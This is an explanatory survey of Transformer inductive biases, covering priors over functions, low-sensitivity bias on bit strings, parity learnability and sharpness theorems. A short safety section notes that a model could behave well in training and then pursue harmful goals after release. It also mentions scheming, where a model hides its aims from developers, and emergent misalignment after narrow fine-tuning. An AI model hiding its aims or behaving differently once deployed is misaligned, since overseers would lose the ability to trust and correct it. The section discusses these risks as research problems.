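# Inductive biases of Transformer language models and how to discover them

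## What an inductive bias is and why data alone does not settle what a model learns

The inductive bias of a learning algorithm is whatever makes it favour one function over others that fit its training data equally well. A function here is a rule that gives an output for every possible input, including inputs that never occurred in training. Almost all large language models are Transformers, a type of neural network. Training adjusts a Transformer's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until its predictions match a large body of text. However large that body is, many functions fit all of it but give different outputs for other inputs, and the Transformer's inductive biases determine which of them it learns.

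The standard definition of bias comes from the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who in 1980 used the word for anything that leads a learner to prefer one generalization to another, apart from agreement with the training examples (quoted in Gordon and desJardins, 1995). This definition covers both a learner that can represent only straight lines and one that can represent any curve but tends to settle on smooth ones. Researchers now often describe inductive biases in terms of probability. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes them as a prior over functions, which is a weight on each function before the learner has seen any data.

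### Two rules that fit the same strings

Suppose a model reads a short string of letters and must answer with one letter. In every training string, the first letter is also the most frequent: "a a b" has the answer a, "b a b b" has the answer b, and "c c a" has the answer c. Copying the first letter fits all of these examples, and so does copying the most frequent letter. The string "a b b" would separate the two rules, since the first gives a and the second gives b, but no such string occurs in training.

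Bayes' rule shows how far the data can go. For a function f and a training set S,

P(f | S) = P(S | f) × P(f) / P(S).

P(f) is the prior. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) point out in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* that when a function must reproduce every training answer, the likelihood P(S | f) is 1 if the function fits and 0 if it does not. Suppose the prior gives 0.09 to copying the first letter and 0.01 to copying the majority, with the other 0.90 spread over other rules. Both rules fit the training data, so both have likelihood 1. P(S) is also the same for both, so the odds after training are still 0.09 to 0.01, or 9 to 1. A million more strings of the same kind may eliminate other rules, but they will not change these odds. A single training string "a b b" with the answer b would rule out copying the first letter.

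Real learning problems leave far more than two candidates. Mingard and colleagues studied functions that take seven bits and return one. There are 128 possible inputs, so a training set of 64 leaves the outputs for the other 64 undetermined, and 2 to the power 64 functions (about 2 × 10¹⁹) fit it perfectly. A learner that picks one of these functions at random does no better than chance on the remaining inputs. A learner therefore needs a bias to generalise, but no bias helps on every problem, because all learners do equally badly when averaged over all possible target functions.

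For a neural network, a function's prior is the probability that randomly drawn parameters compute it, so a prior of 0.09 means that 9% of random settings copy the first letter. Mingard and colleagues changed this prior by drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution, while keeping the data and architecture the same. This weakened the network's preference for simple functions, where a function is simpler if the list of its outputs compresses further. Both versions reached zero training error, but the one with the weaker preference made many more mistakes on new inputs when the target function was simple. These were fully connected networks, which have a simpler design than Transformers.

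One step in this argument needs evidence, because networks are trained by gradient descent, which changes the parameters in many small steps that reduce the error, rather than by drawing random parameters until a draw fits. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) states that the prior contains the whole inductive bias only to the extent that training approximates Bayesian updating. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, 2020) tested this approximation on a range of architectures and datasets. The probability that stochastic gradient descent (SGD, which estimates each step from a small batch of examples) arrived at a function correlated closely with the Bayesian estimate, with smaller differences that depended on training settings. On that evidence, if the prior favors copying the first letter by 9 to 1 and no third rule fits, roughly nine training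 runs in ten should learn to copy it. The approximation is good enough to make priors worth measuring, but the training procedure can still add other biases.

### The parts of a Transformer

A tokeniser first cuts text into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters. The network looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and, in the basic design, adds a positional encoding, a second vector that marks the token's place in the sequence. The sum starts a running vector at each position, the residual stream. Every later component reads from this stream and adds its output back to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, write one layer as

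new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output.

The additions are the residual connections. Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head computes a query, a key and a value at every position. Position i gives position j a weight that grows with the match between i's query and j's key. The weights sum to 1, and the head returns the weighted average of the values. A language model also has a mask that lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then works on each position separately, using two matrix multiplications with a non-linear function between them.

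Layer normalisation controls the size of these vectors. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, with a small constant added for stability. When the entries are nearly equal, the divisor is tiny, so small differences are magnified. After the last layer, the network converts the stream into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and next-token training raises the probability of the token that came next.

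This architecture can easily implement both rules from the example. An attention head that puts all its weight on the first position carries the first letter to the end of the string. A head that weights all positions equally returns an average, from which later components can determine the most common letter.

### Expressivity and learnability

Expressivity concerns what a model can compute under some setting of its parameters, while learnability concerns what training finds in practice. The standard example of a gap between them is PARITY, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an even number of ones. Flipping any bit changes the answer, so the function is as sensitive to its input as possible.

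In 2020 Michael Hahn proved that, under two formal models of attention, no Transformer can compute PARITY at every input length. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) reviews the later work. David Chiang and Peter Cholak showed in 2022 that layer normalisation removes the obstacle, so a suitable parameter setting exists, but they also found that training by gradient descent did not find it. Other experimenters have repeatedly found PARITY hard to train, and solutions that work on short strings fail on longer ones. Recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time, learn PARITY easily and extend it to longer strings. What a Transformer can compute is therefore a poor guide to what it will learn. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the formal results, calls relating them to real trained models a central challenge for the field.

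Learnability theorems also do not always predict what Transformers learn on inputs of ordinary length. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that PARITY is unlearnable on long enough inputs, and the same proof covers FIRST, the function that returns the first bit. Yet Hahn and Rofin list FIRST among the functions that Transformers learn well. Both results can hold if learning fails only on inputs longer than experimenters have tried.

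### Looking inside a trained network

Two networks can give the same answers on every test and compute them differently, so some evidence about biases comes from the computation itself. Researchers describe this computation in terms of circuits, which are sets of components and connections that together carry out an identifiable computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) in practice treat a circuit as a sparse part of the network that recovers a substantial share of the full model's performance on a task. They extracted 75 circuits for one copying task from five language models and found that circuits with different connections did the same job, so a circuit found by a search need not be the only correct description.

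Ablation removes a component's activity and measures how much performance drops. If performance collapses, the behaviour depended on the component. The experimenter may set the component's output to zero, replace it with its average, or substitute its value from another input, and this choice can change the result.

In activation patching, the experimenter runs the network on a clean input and on an altered one that lacks the relevant information, then reruns it on one of these inputs with one component's activity copied from the other run. If the output changes accordingly, that activity helps cause the output. However, *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) shows that, for an idealised class of models, patching one site at a time does not detect some differences between candidate mechanisms.

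A linear probe is a linear model that researchers fit to a network's internal activity to predict some property of the input, such as which letter is most frequent. A successful probe shows that the information is present and easy to read out, but showing that the network uses it requires an intervention such as ablation.

### Where the biases come from

Every choice that goes into training can shift the odds between functions. The clearest demonstrations hold the data fixed and change one other thing.

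Teney and colleagues changed the architecture of a standard Transformer by replacing its non-linear functions with curves fitted to a particular task. They then froze the curves and trained new networks from scratch. On four-digit addition, training converged two to three times faster. The gains rarely carried over to other algorithmic tasks, and many of the modified designs did worse than the standard one on those tasks. On natural language, the improvements were small but transferred between datasets. The standard design therefore has a bias, which suits natural language better than arithmetic.

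Initialisation can matter just as much. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained two-layer Transformers to sort lists of 16 different integers, keeping the data in the same order and varying only the starting weights. Every network sorted perfectly at the training length. When the second attention layer was ablated, however, some networks kept full accuracy while the others fell to about zero, which showed that they had learned two distinct algorithms, one using a single attention layer and the other using both. Only the networks that used both layers went on to sort longer lists almost perfectly. Adjusting the scale of the initial weights in each layer steered training towards either solution. The sorting result runs against the common expectation that the simpler solution generalises further,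 although the one-layer solution did generalise better on the related task of finding the smallest number in a list. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, likewise found that the scale of the initial weights determined whether a Transformer learned the component operations of a task or memorised their combinations.

The optimiser, the procedure that turns errors into parameter changes, is another source of inductive bias. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, trained small networks on three versions of a digit-recognition task in succession. Even from identical starting weights, networks trained with an optimiser called Shampoo developed internal representations that occupied fewer dimensions than those from two common alternatives, and they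 forgot less of the earlier tasks. Test error can fail to reveal such differences. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) reports that, in financial time-series forecasting, different optimisers selected different functions with statistically indistinguishable test errors. These experiments show that the effect exists, but neither involved language models, so its size in a large Transformer remains an open question.

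The training objective determines which mistakes are penalized. Gatmiry and colleagues counted errors only on the sorted output, so their networks were not trained to predict the random list that came before it. If a model is instead trained to predict every token of every string, letter counts in the first-or-majority example might help it predict tokens that come well before the answer.

Data constrains what a model learns, but the proportions and order of the examples can also act as a bias. One-layer sorters fail on lists of consecutive integers, even short ones. Random lists of 16 integers are almost never consecutive, so this failure adds almost nothing to the training error. Both algorithms fit the lists that training is likely to contain, but they do not fit all possible lists equally well.

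The way a tokeniser splits a word affects the probability a model gives it, though ideally it would not. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) tested this with a natural experiment in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*. Tokenisers rank candidate word pieces and admit those above an arbitrary cut-off to the vocabulary, so pieces just above and just below it are otherwise alike. Being in the vocabulary raised the probability of a piece's characters by a factor of up to 17 in small models and about 2.7 in models with 850 million parameters.

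Training gives a model's weights biases that random weights lack, and the next round of training starts from those weights. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained a billion-parameter model on an artificial formal language before English. It needed 33% fewer tokens to reach the same loss as a model trained only on English. In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) cite a replication in which this benefit varied with model size, tokeniser and language, and they investigate what such early training passes on.

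They first trained models on ordinary text, then discarded the vocabulary and everything tied to it and trained again on English. The models kept much of their head start, which they traced to an induction circuit. One attention head records which token preceded each position, and a later one, the induction head, uses that record to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. Given "a b c a b", the circuit predicts c. After 30 million words of the second training, a randomly initialized network with only this circuit transplanted into it had 79% of the full gain. Transplanting randomly chosen heads instead gave 37%, and a hand-built version of the circuit, which contained no information about any language, gave the full gain.

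The advantage shrank as untreated models formed their own induction circuits. By 300 million words, models that had started on an artificial bracket language were ahead of those that had started on English. A learned bias can therefore be specific and causally important but matter only for a while. Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a narrower task. Because biases can be learned, the prior for fine-tuning comes from everything the model learned before, and the odds for a random network may not predict it.

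### Why the question matters for safety

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, treats this as an open problem in alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers intend. *Learning Theory*, part of AISI's research agenda, notes that training data determine a model's behaviour only on a narrow range of inputs, while real-world use always brings new ones. On those new inputs, behaviour depends more on the model's biases than on its training error. Some biases may favour robust concepts, while others may favour fragile shortcuts, flattery or leaks of private information. In the worst case, a model could behave well throughout training and then pursue harmful goals after release. AISI says that most current explanations of such failures come after the fact, and that developers need a theory that could predict them.

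Researchers disagree about whether "inductive bias" is the right term for high-level tendencies such as scheming, in which a model hides its aims from its developers. Most of the technical literature uses the term for much lower-level preferences, such as a preference for functions that depend on few input bits, and nobody has derived a tendency to scheme from these. Some researchers who study high-level tendencies therefore prefer to talk about generalisation and measure it directly.

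Mitchell's definition covers both uses, and there is some evidence that priors matter at the higher level too. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied models that become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Internal activity recorded before the fine-tuning predicted how well aligned the models' answers to particular questions would be afterwards. The starting state therefore carries information about the outcome, but this result does not identify which preference is involved or connect it to anything researchers have measured on strings of bits.

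## Experiments on bit strings: a preference for insensitive functions

Transformers tend to learn functions whose output seldom changes when one bit of the input changes. Researchers established this using strings of zeros and ones, where a function is a table of outputs and they can calculate or estimate its complexity.

### Measuring sensitivity

A Boolean function gives one output bit for every string of n bits. Its sensitivity at a string x is the number of single-bit changes to x that change the output:

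s(f, x) = the number of positions i where f(x) ≠ f(x with bit i flipped).

The average sensitivity, s(f), is the mean of this number over all 2ⁿ strings. Dividing it by n gives the length-normalised form, S(f) = s(f)/n, which is the probability that flipping a random bit of a random string changes the output.

On three bits, flipping any bit changes the value of PARITY, so all eight strings have sensitivity 3. MAJORITY returns the more common bit. No single flip changes its value for 000 or 111, so these two strings have sensitivity 0. Each of the other six strings has two matching bits and one that differs. Flipping either of the matching bits changes the majority, so these strings have sensitivity 2, and the average over all eight strings is (2 × 0 + 6 × 2)/8 = 1.5. FIRST depends only on the first bit, so every string has sensitivity 1.

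| Function on 3 bits | At 000 and 111 | At the other six strings | Average | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARITY | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| MAJORITY | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| FIRST | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |

The normalised sensitivities of the three functions diverge as strings get longer. At 100 bits, PARITY's is still 1, while MAJORITY's has fallen to about 0.08 and FIRST's to 0.01.

A typical Boolean function scores close to 1/2. If a coin toss decides the output for each string, two strings that differ in one bit have different outputs with probability 1/2. On 20 bits there are more than ten million such pairs, so the share with different outputs is almost always within a fraction of a percentage point of 1/2. A learner with no bias, equally likely to compute any function, would also score about 1/2.

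### Untrained networks

Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, began this line of work for Transformers. They compared Transformers with recurrent networks, mainly a common type called the LSTM. In their first experiment, they gave networks random weights and, without training them, treated each one as a function on bit strings (usually of length 20) and estimated its sensitivity from 10,000 sampled strings.

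They drew the weights in four ways. Two used large values, either spread evenly between −10 and 10 or normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. The other two were versions of Xavier initialisation, a common starting point for real training, which uses smaller weights in wider networks. With large weights, most Transformers had very low sensitivity, while LSTMs had much higher sensitivity, though still below 1/2. With Xavier weights, both architectures had low sensitivity, and that of Transformers was somewhat lower than that of LSTMs.

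Adding layers made sensitive functions more likely in both architectures, but even 12-layer Transformers were much more biased towards low sensitivity than one-layer recurrent networks. The normalised sensitivity of random Transformers fell as strings grew longer, while that of LSTMs remained high at lengths up to 200.

Bhattamishra and colleagues also searched for PARITY directly. On strings of length 5, a function chosen at random has less than a one in two billion chance of being PARITY. About one in 30,000 of the ten million small random LSTMs they sampled computed it, while none of the ten million random Transformers did.

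They were unsure what caused the difference, but noticed that attention in their random Transformers behaved much like hard attention, in which a head puts all its weight on selected positions instead of spreading it. This may partly explain the difference, because hard-attention Transformers can compute only functions of low average sensitivity. Later theorems trace the bias to the geometry of the parameter space. Hahn and Rofin show that Transformers computing highly sensitive functions are isolated in that space.

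The low scores do not depend on weights as large as 10. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* repeats the sampling on strings of length 100 with four initialisations, one of which uses weights between −1 and 1. In all four conditions, most of the sampled strings had sensitivity at or near 0. If coin tosses set the outputs of a function on 100 bits, on average only one of the 2¹⁰⁰ strings would have sensitivity 0. The result therefore cannot be explained by insensitive functions being more numerous.

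### From random networks to trained ones

Random networks reveal the prior, meaning how likely each function is before training. Mingard found that, among functions that fit the data, gradient descent tends to find those with higher prior probability. Bhattamishra and colleagues infer that if the same is true of Transformers, training could favour insensitive functions too.

The evidence for that step is strong for the networks it covers. In one of Mingard's experiments, a network sorted 100 test images into two classes, so there were 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of answers. A few tens of these sets accounted for 90% of the probability, both for trained networks and in the Bayesian estimate, and the two probabilities for a given set usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The experiments tested fully connected networks, convolutional networks (a design for images) and LSTMs, but no Transformers.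 The Bayesian estimate also relied on an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

The argument also needs the right prior. The starkest contrast between Transformers and LSTMs came from weights far larger than those that training normally starts from. The training data also rules out many of the least sensitive functions immediately. For example, a function that always returns 0 has sensitivity 0, but it cannot fit a training set that contains both labels. The argument therefore depends on how the prior distributes probability among the remaining functions, which cannot be determined from the average score of random networks.

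The second experiment therefore measured trained networks. Bhattamishra and colleagues drew 1,000 random strings of length 40, gave each a random label, and trained Transformers and LSTMs until they fitted every label. They did this for 20 datasets, with 100 runs of each architecture, and estimated sensitivity after every pass through the data.

Random labels make this a good test of bias because no rule determines the labels of strings outside the training set. The data also contain almost no information about sensitivity. With 1,000 strings drawn from about a trillion, the chance that some pair differs by a single bit is roughly 1 in 50,000, so the training set almost never shows how flipping one bit changes the label. Even so, the Transformers learned functions of much lower sensitivity than the LSTMs did. Both fit the same data perfectly, so the difference must come from the learners.

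Sensitivity rose during training in both architectures, so the networks passed through less sensitive functions before they reached ones that fitted all the labels. Training to zero error also matters because low sensitivity can result from failed training as well as from a bias. When *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry* repeated the random-label test with randomly chosen settings, some Transformers never learned the labels, and their sensitivity stayed near 0.

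### Sparse functions and wrong labels

A function is k-sparse if it depends on at most k of its n input bits. Its average sensitivity is then at most k, so its normalised sensitivity is at most k/n. For example, the normalised sensitivity is 0.1 for the parity of 4 bits in a 40-bit string and 1 for the parity of all 40. If Transformers favour insensitive functions, they should also favour sparse ones.

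Bhattamishra and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs on 30,000 strings of length 40. When the task was to compute the parity of all 40 bits, LSTMs generalised easily, while Transformers struggled even to fit the training data. When the parity depended on only 4 of the bits, Transformers generalised well, while LSTMs reached 100% accuracy on the training data but stayed near chance (50%) on new strings.

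A further experiment combined both rules in one dataset. The first bit of each 30-bit string determined whether the label was the parity of all the bits or of only 4. LSTMs fitted all the training data but, on new strings, got only the full-parity half right. Transformers got only the 4-bit half right, and their training accuracy levelled off at about 75%, the score expected from labelling one half correctly and the other at random.

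The experimenters then flipped between 5% and 20% of the training labels on the 4-bit parity task. Transformers still scored perfectly on clean test data. Their training accuracy settled at the share of labels that were correct, so they had learned the rule without memorising the flipped labels. In some runs they began to memorise those labels after much more training. On ten random 5-sparse functions of 50 bits with 10% of the labels wrong, Transformers generalised perfectly every time. LSTMs reached 100% on the training data, including the wrong labels, but stayed below 75% on new strings.

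Bhattamishra and colleagues say that the low-sensitivity bias does not directly explain the Transformers' success on sparse functions. They could not say how Transformers find the relevant bits or why LSTMs overfit. The advantage also has limits. With only 1,000 training examples, Transformers overfitted the 4-bit parity in every run, and with 5 relevant bits among 100 they did not generalise well. On strings of up to 20 bits, both architectures learned both kinds of parity. Neither architecture learned either kind with plain SGD. The successes all used Adam, a variant that adjusts the step size for each parameter. A prior over random networks is the same for both optimisers, so it cannot account for that difference.

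### Noisy inputs and the wrong function

In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied noise in the inputs rather than the labels. They computed each label from a clean string, then flipped each bit of the string with probability p before showing it to the network. They asked whether a network trained on these corrupted strings would give the right answers on clean ones.

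This kind of noise can make a simpler function predict better than the true one. Suppose the true function returns 1 only for 111, and each bit flips with probability 0.3. When the network receives 111, the clean string was also 111 with probability 0.7³, or about 0.34, so 0 is the better guess, as it is for every other string. The most accurate predictor on the noisy data is therefore the constant function 0, which has sensitivity 0, while the true function has an average sensitivity of 0.75.

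Peters and colleagues prove that this is the usual direction. For a random function on many bits, the best predictor from noisy inputs has an average normalised sensitivity of about

(1/π) × arccos[2p(1 − p) / (p² + (1 − p)²)].

At p = 0.2 this is 0.34, down from 0.5 for the function itself. PARITY, and MAJORITY on an odd number of bits, are exceptions because they remain their own best predictors under noise. Transformers often learned the true function from corrupted strings on sparse versions of these two. When the target was the majority of 5 bits in a string of 20 or 40, the median of 300 Transformers beat the best of 300 LSTMs at modest noise levels.

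These functions, which experimenters usually pick, are unrepresentative. Peters and colleagues generated 3,200 random sparse functions on 10-bit strings, each depending on 5 to 7 of the bits, with flip rates of up to 0.3. Transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy test strings, with little overfitting, but typically failed on clean ones. The more the true function's sensitivity exceeded that of the best predictor for noisy strings, the worse they did on clean ones.

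That result alone does not establish the bias, because in these 3,200 functions the less sensitive solution also tended to make fewer errors on the noisy data. A learner with no preference for simplicity would therefore have favored it too. To separate the two causes, the team searched for a function where the true rule and the best noisy predictor make almost the same number of errors but differ widely in sensitivity. They chose the function that returns 1 when exactly 3 or 4 of 8 relevant bits are ones.

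When trained on noisy examples of this function, Transformers moved towards the less sensitive solution. LSTMs also failed to learn the function, but they did so by memorising the training data. Adding a term to the training loss that rewarded sensitivity let Transformers learn the true function, but only if the term's weight was in a narrow range. The added term did not help with a different target, for which the simpler solution was much more accurate on noisy data.

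The intervention is good evidence that low-sensitivity bias caused the failure, at least for this function. But the team chose this function to expose the problem, and accuracy on its noisy data was only between 50% and 60%. The effect also depends on heavy noise, since below a flip rate of about 10% the best predictor on noisy data was usually the true function. Peters and colleagues suggest that errors in ordinary text could similarly make it harder for language models to learn arithmetic, but their bit-string experiments did not test this.

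### Longer inputs, real text and other measures

All the networks in these experiments were tiny compared with language models. In one experiment by Peters and colleagues, the median Transformer had about 32,500 parameters. The strings also had a fixed length, which matters. Bhattamishra and colleagues tested versions of sparse parity and sparse majority with a meaningless third symbol inserted at random between the bits, so the length varied and the relevant bits moved around. These functions were still insensitive in an informal sense, but the advantage of Transformers largely disappeared. Both architectures did well on short strings and badly on long ones.

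Sensitivity has to be defined differently for text, because a word, unlike a bit, has no single opposite. Bhattamishra and colleagues replaced each word of a film review with a random word ten times and recorded how often the predicted sentiment changed. Sensitivity rose during training in both architectures, as it had on bit strings, but this time Transformers did not end up less sensitive than LSTMs.

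Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, reached a different conclusion. They measured how models respond to random changes to single tokens, which in images are small patches, and found Transformers less sensitive than LSTMs and several other architectures across language and vision tasks. Lower sensitivity correlated with greater robustness, and training Transformers to be less sensitive made them more robust still. Lower sensitivity also tracked progress during grokking, in which test accuracy jumps long after a network has fitted its training data. Because the studies disagree about LSTMs on text, the bit-string comparison can't be assumed to hold for language, and the answer may depend on the task and on how the experimenter alters a word.

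Such a bias may still suit language. A review's verdict often depends on a few words, so the function that labels reviews correctly is fairly insensitive to changes in the rest. Bhattamishra and colleagues found that both architectures learned real review labels within a few passes through the data but needed far longer to fit random ones.

Sensitivity is also only one measure of complexity. On 7-bit strings, Bhattamishra and colleagues compared it with three others, including the length of the shortest logical formula of a standard form that computes the function. The measures correlated across random networks, but they can give very different results for a particular function. PARITY has the highest possible sensitivity, yet a machine with two internal states can compute it by switching state whenever it reads a 1. Measured by the number of states needed, PARITY is among the simplest functions,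 but it is still hard for Transformers.

Even two measures based on sensitivity can disagree about which function is less sensitive. On 100-bit strings, FIRST has an average sensitivity of 1, while MAJORITY has an average of about 8. But about 84% of strings have sensitivity 0 under MAJORITY and none do under FIRST, so MAJORITY is less sensitive by that measure. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry*, every Transformer trained on either function at this length learned it perfectly. Because the functions were learned separately, these results do not show which one a Transformer would learn from data that fit both.

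## Proofs about why sensitive functions are hard to learn

Transformers can compute PARITY at every input length, but training does not find weights that do so. Several theorems explain both this gap and the general bias towards insensitive functions by what happens when a network's weights change slightly.

### Weights that exist but that training does not find

*Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) gives the weights of a two-layer Transformer that computes PARITY by counting. In the first layer, an attention head weights all n positions equally, so its output contains k/n, where k is the number of ones. At each position i, the MLP compares k/n with i/n, which the positional encoding supplies, and marks the position if the two are equal. In the second layer, one head gives more weight to odd positions and another to even ones. The difference between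 their outputs shows whether the marked position, k, is odd or even.

The network answers correctly at every length, but its confidence shrinks as strings get longer. When n is even, the final output is at most 2/n² in size, so at n = 100 the correct answer gets a probability of about 50.005%. Layer normalisation can raise the confidence to any desired level if the small constant in its divisor is zero.

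Training did not find such weights, even in networks with the same number of layers and heads and the same positional encodings. To see why, Chiang and Cholak started from the hand-built solution and varied only the weight that produces k/n. The loss rose and fell so sharply with small changes in this weight that even a small error in it would make it hard for gradient descent to recover the solution. These swings result from the counting method. When a string has 50 ones, raising the weight by 2% makes the network mark position 51 instead of 50, which flips its answer.

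That construction used a positional encoding that depends on the length of the whole string, which language models normally do not have. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) proves that the average sensitivity of any function a one-layer Transformer computes grows no faster than √n, up to logarithmic factors. PARITY's average sensitivity is n, so computing it takes at least two layers. The paper also constructs a four-layer Transformer for PARITY that uses ordinary attention and no layer normalisation, and works with or without a language model's mask. Its positional encodings do not depend on the total length, but some of their entries grow at least as fast as the tenth power of the position, which is 10²⁰ at position 100. The paper does not test whether training can find such weights.

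### How one bit comes to matter

If a head spreads its attention evenly over 100 positions, flipping one bit changes one of the 100 values it averages, so its output changes by about a hundredth. In a Transformer without layer normalisation, flipping a bit changes the output at any other position by at most a constant divided by the string length n. The constant depends on the size of the weights and positional encodings, and the four-layer construction avoids this limit by using encodings that grow with n. With bounded encodings, each bit's influence shrinks as the string gets longer, but computing PARITY requires every flip to reverse the answer.

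Layer normalisation can make up the difference, because it magnifies small differences between a vector's entries. Hahn and Rofin measure this with a quantity they call the blowup. For each layer they take the largest magnification at any position and add 1, then multiply the results across layers. They prove that

C × (average of blowup²) ≥ asₙ(f)/√(n log n) − H/n.

Here asₙ(f) is the average sensitivity of the function f on strings of length n, H is the number of attention heads in a layer, and C grows with the size of the weights. For PARITY, the right-hand side grows almost as fast as √n, so longer strings require larger weights, more magnification or both. For MAJORITY and FIRST, the right-hand side tends to zero or below, so the inequality doesn't require larger weights or more magnification for longer strings.

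Trained networks followed this pattern. Among networks that had learned PARITY at a given length, those with smaller weights had more magnification, and the combined amount of weight and magnification rose with length. For less sensitive functions, length made no visible difference.

A network that relies on magnification for its sensitivity is fragile to small changes in its weights. Layer normalisation magnifies a vector a thousandfold only if its entries differ by about a thousandth. If a small random change to the weights adds differences of about a hundredth, the magnification drops to about a hundredfold. In a vector with hundreds of entries, a random change is very unlikely to leave them all nearly equal, so the magnification falls sharply and the network loses most of its sensitivity.

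### The sharpness theorem

Sharpness measures how much a network's outputs change when its weights change slightly. Let T_θ(x) be the output, −1 or 1, of a Transformer with weights θ on the string x. Hahn and Rofin define

sharpness(ρ, n) = average of (T_θ₊Δ(x) − T_θ(x))²,

where the average runs over all strings x of length n and all weight changes Δ of size ρ. For a Transformer with L layers whose width d is more than 12L, they prove that

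lim(ρ→0) lim inf(n→∞) sharpness(ρ, n) ≥ lim inf(n→∞) asₙ(f)/n − L × exp(−Ω(d)).

The last term is tiny in a wide network. The term before it, asₙ(f)/n, is the normalised sensitivity. It is 1 for PARITY at every length, so the bound is close to 1. Answering 0 to every string would also give a mean squared error of 1, so on long enough strings an arbitrarily small random change to the weights can do about as much damage as replacing every answer with 0. For MAJORITY and FIRST, the normalised sensitivity falls towards 0 as strings get longer, so the theorem sets no minimum sharpness for either.

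The theorem first fixes the size of the weight change and then lets the strings grow, so a small enough change may still do no harm at any given length. The theorem helps explain why networks that learn PARITY on short strings fail on longer ones. Even if training came very close to weights that work at every length, the remaining error would spoil the answers on long enough strings.

The same bound holds, on average over random training sets, when sharpness is averaged over only the training strings, even if no two of those strings differ by only one bit. A flat solution, one that changes little when its weights change slightly, must therefore have limited sensitivity on all strings, including those outside the training set. To the extent that gradient descent favours flat solutions, this would explain why Transformers trained on random labels learned relatively insensitive functions.

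Hahn and Rofin tested this idea with random functions on 10-bit strings. They trained Transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible inputs and recorded how the networks filled in the remaining outputs. The completed functions were less sensitive than the originals. New Transformers trained on all 1,024 outputs of a completed function also reached flatter solutions than those trained on the original.

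Hahn and Rofin also trained networks on strings of 4 to 30 bits. Sharpness rose steadily with length for PARITY, while for MAJORITY and FIRST it was orders of magnitude lower and barely rose. In 39 successful runs on PARITY at length 25, the loss fell suddenly to zero just as sharpness jumped. Training can therefore reach a sharp solution when strings are short. Because they discarded the runs that did not converge, the results show how sharp the solutions are but not how often training finds them.

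### Strings that no single flip can change

A function's average sensitivity may not show how sensitivity varies from string to string. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, by Blanka Kövér and colleagues, therefore studies a function's sensitivity profile, which lists how many strings have each possible sensitivity. The most important entry is K₀(N), the number of strings of length N with sensitivity 0.

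Suppose someone draws a Transformer's weights at random from a bounded region. Kövér and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the resulting network has at least

N^((D − 1)/(2L) − 5)

strings of sensitivity 0 at every sufficiently large length N, where D is the width and L the number of layers. If a function has fewer such strings than this at all large lengths, the weights that compute it at every length form a set of measure zero. A random draw has no chance of landing in such a set, just as a random point on a line has no chance of being exactly the midpoint.

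The proof relies on the same fragility. For a fixed string, random weights rarely produce strong magnification, because all D entries of a vector would have to be nearly equal. Without strong magnification, a single flip moves the output by less than 2ξ on a long string. The proof requires the output to be at least ξ for one answer and at most −ξ for the other, so the flip cannot change the answer. In a wide enough network, the probability of an exception falls so fast with length that its sum over all lengths is finite. The Borel–Cantelli lemma then implies that exceptions occur at only finitely many lengths.

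The two theorems disagree about FIRST:

| Function | Sharpness bound on long strings | Strings with sensitivity 0 | Ruled out on long strings by the profile theorem | Result of training at length 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARITY | about 1 | none | yes | not learned |
| FIRST | 0 | none | yes | learned perfectly |
| MAJORITY | 0 | most | no | learned perfectly |

Like FIRST, the parity of any fixed set of bits, however small, has no strings of sensitivity 0, so the profile theorem rules it out too. MAJORITY has far more strings of sensitivity 0 than the theorem requires. Kövér and colleagues conjecture that the weights that compute MAJORITY fill a region of positive volume.

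These results assume that the constant in layer normalisation is zero. Real software uses a small positive value, such as 10⁻⁵, which limits the magnification to a factor of about 316 per layer. Kövér and colleagues prove that with any positive value, a Transformer cannot keep a fixed margin at all input lengths on any non-constant function, even MAJORITY.

### How long is long enough?

The formula shows roughly how long inputs must be before the theorem can apply. For a network with width 768 and 12 layers, the exponent is 767/24 − 5, or about 26.96. N^26.96 is larger than 2^N, the total number of strings of length N, for every N from 2 to 207. No network can have more strings of sensitivity 0 than there are strings, so the guarantee cannot begin before length 208.

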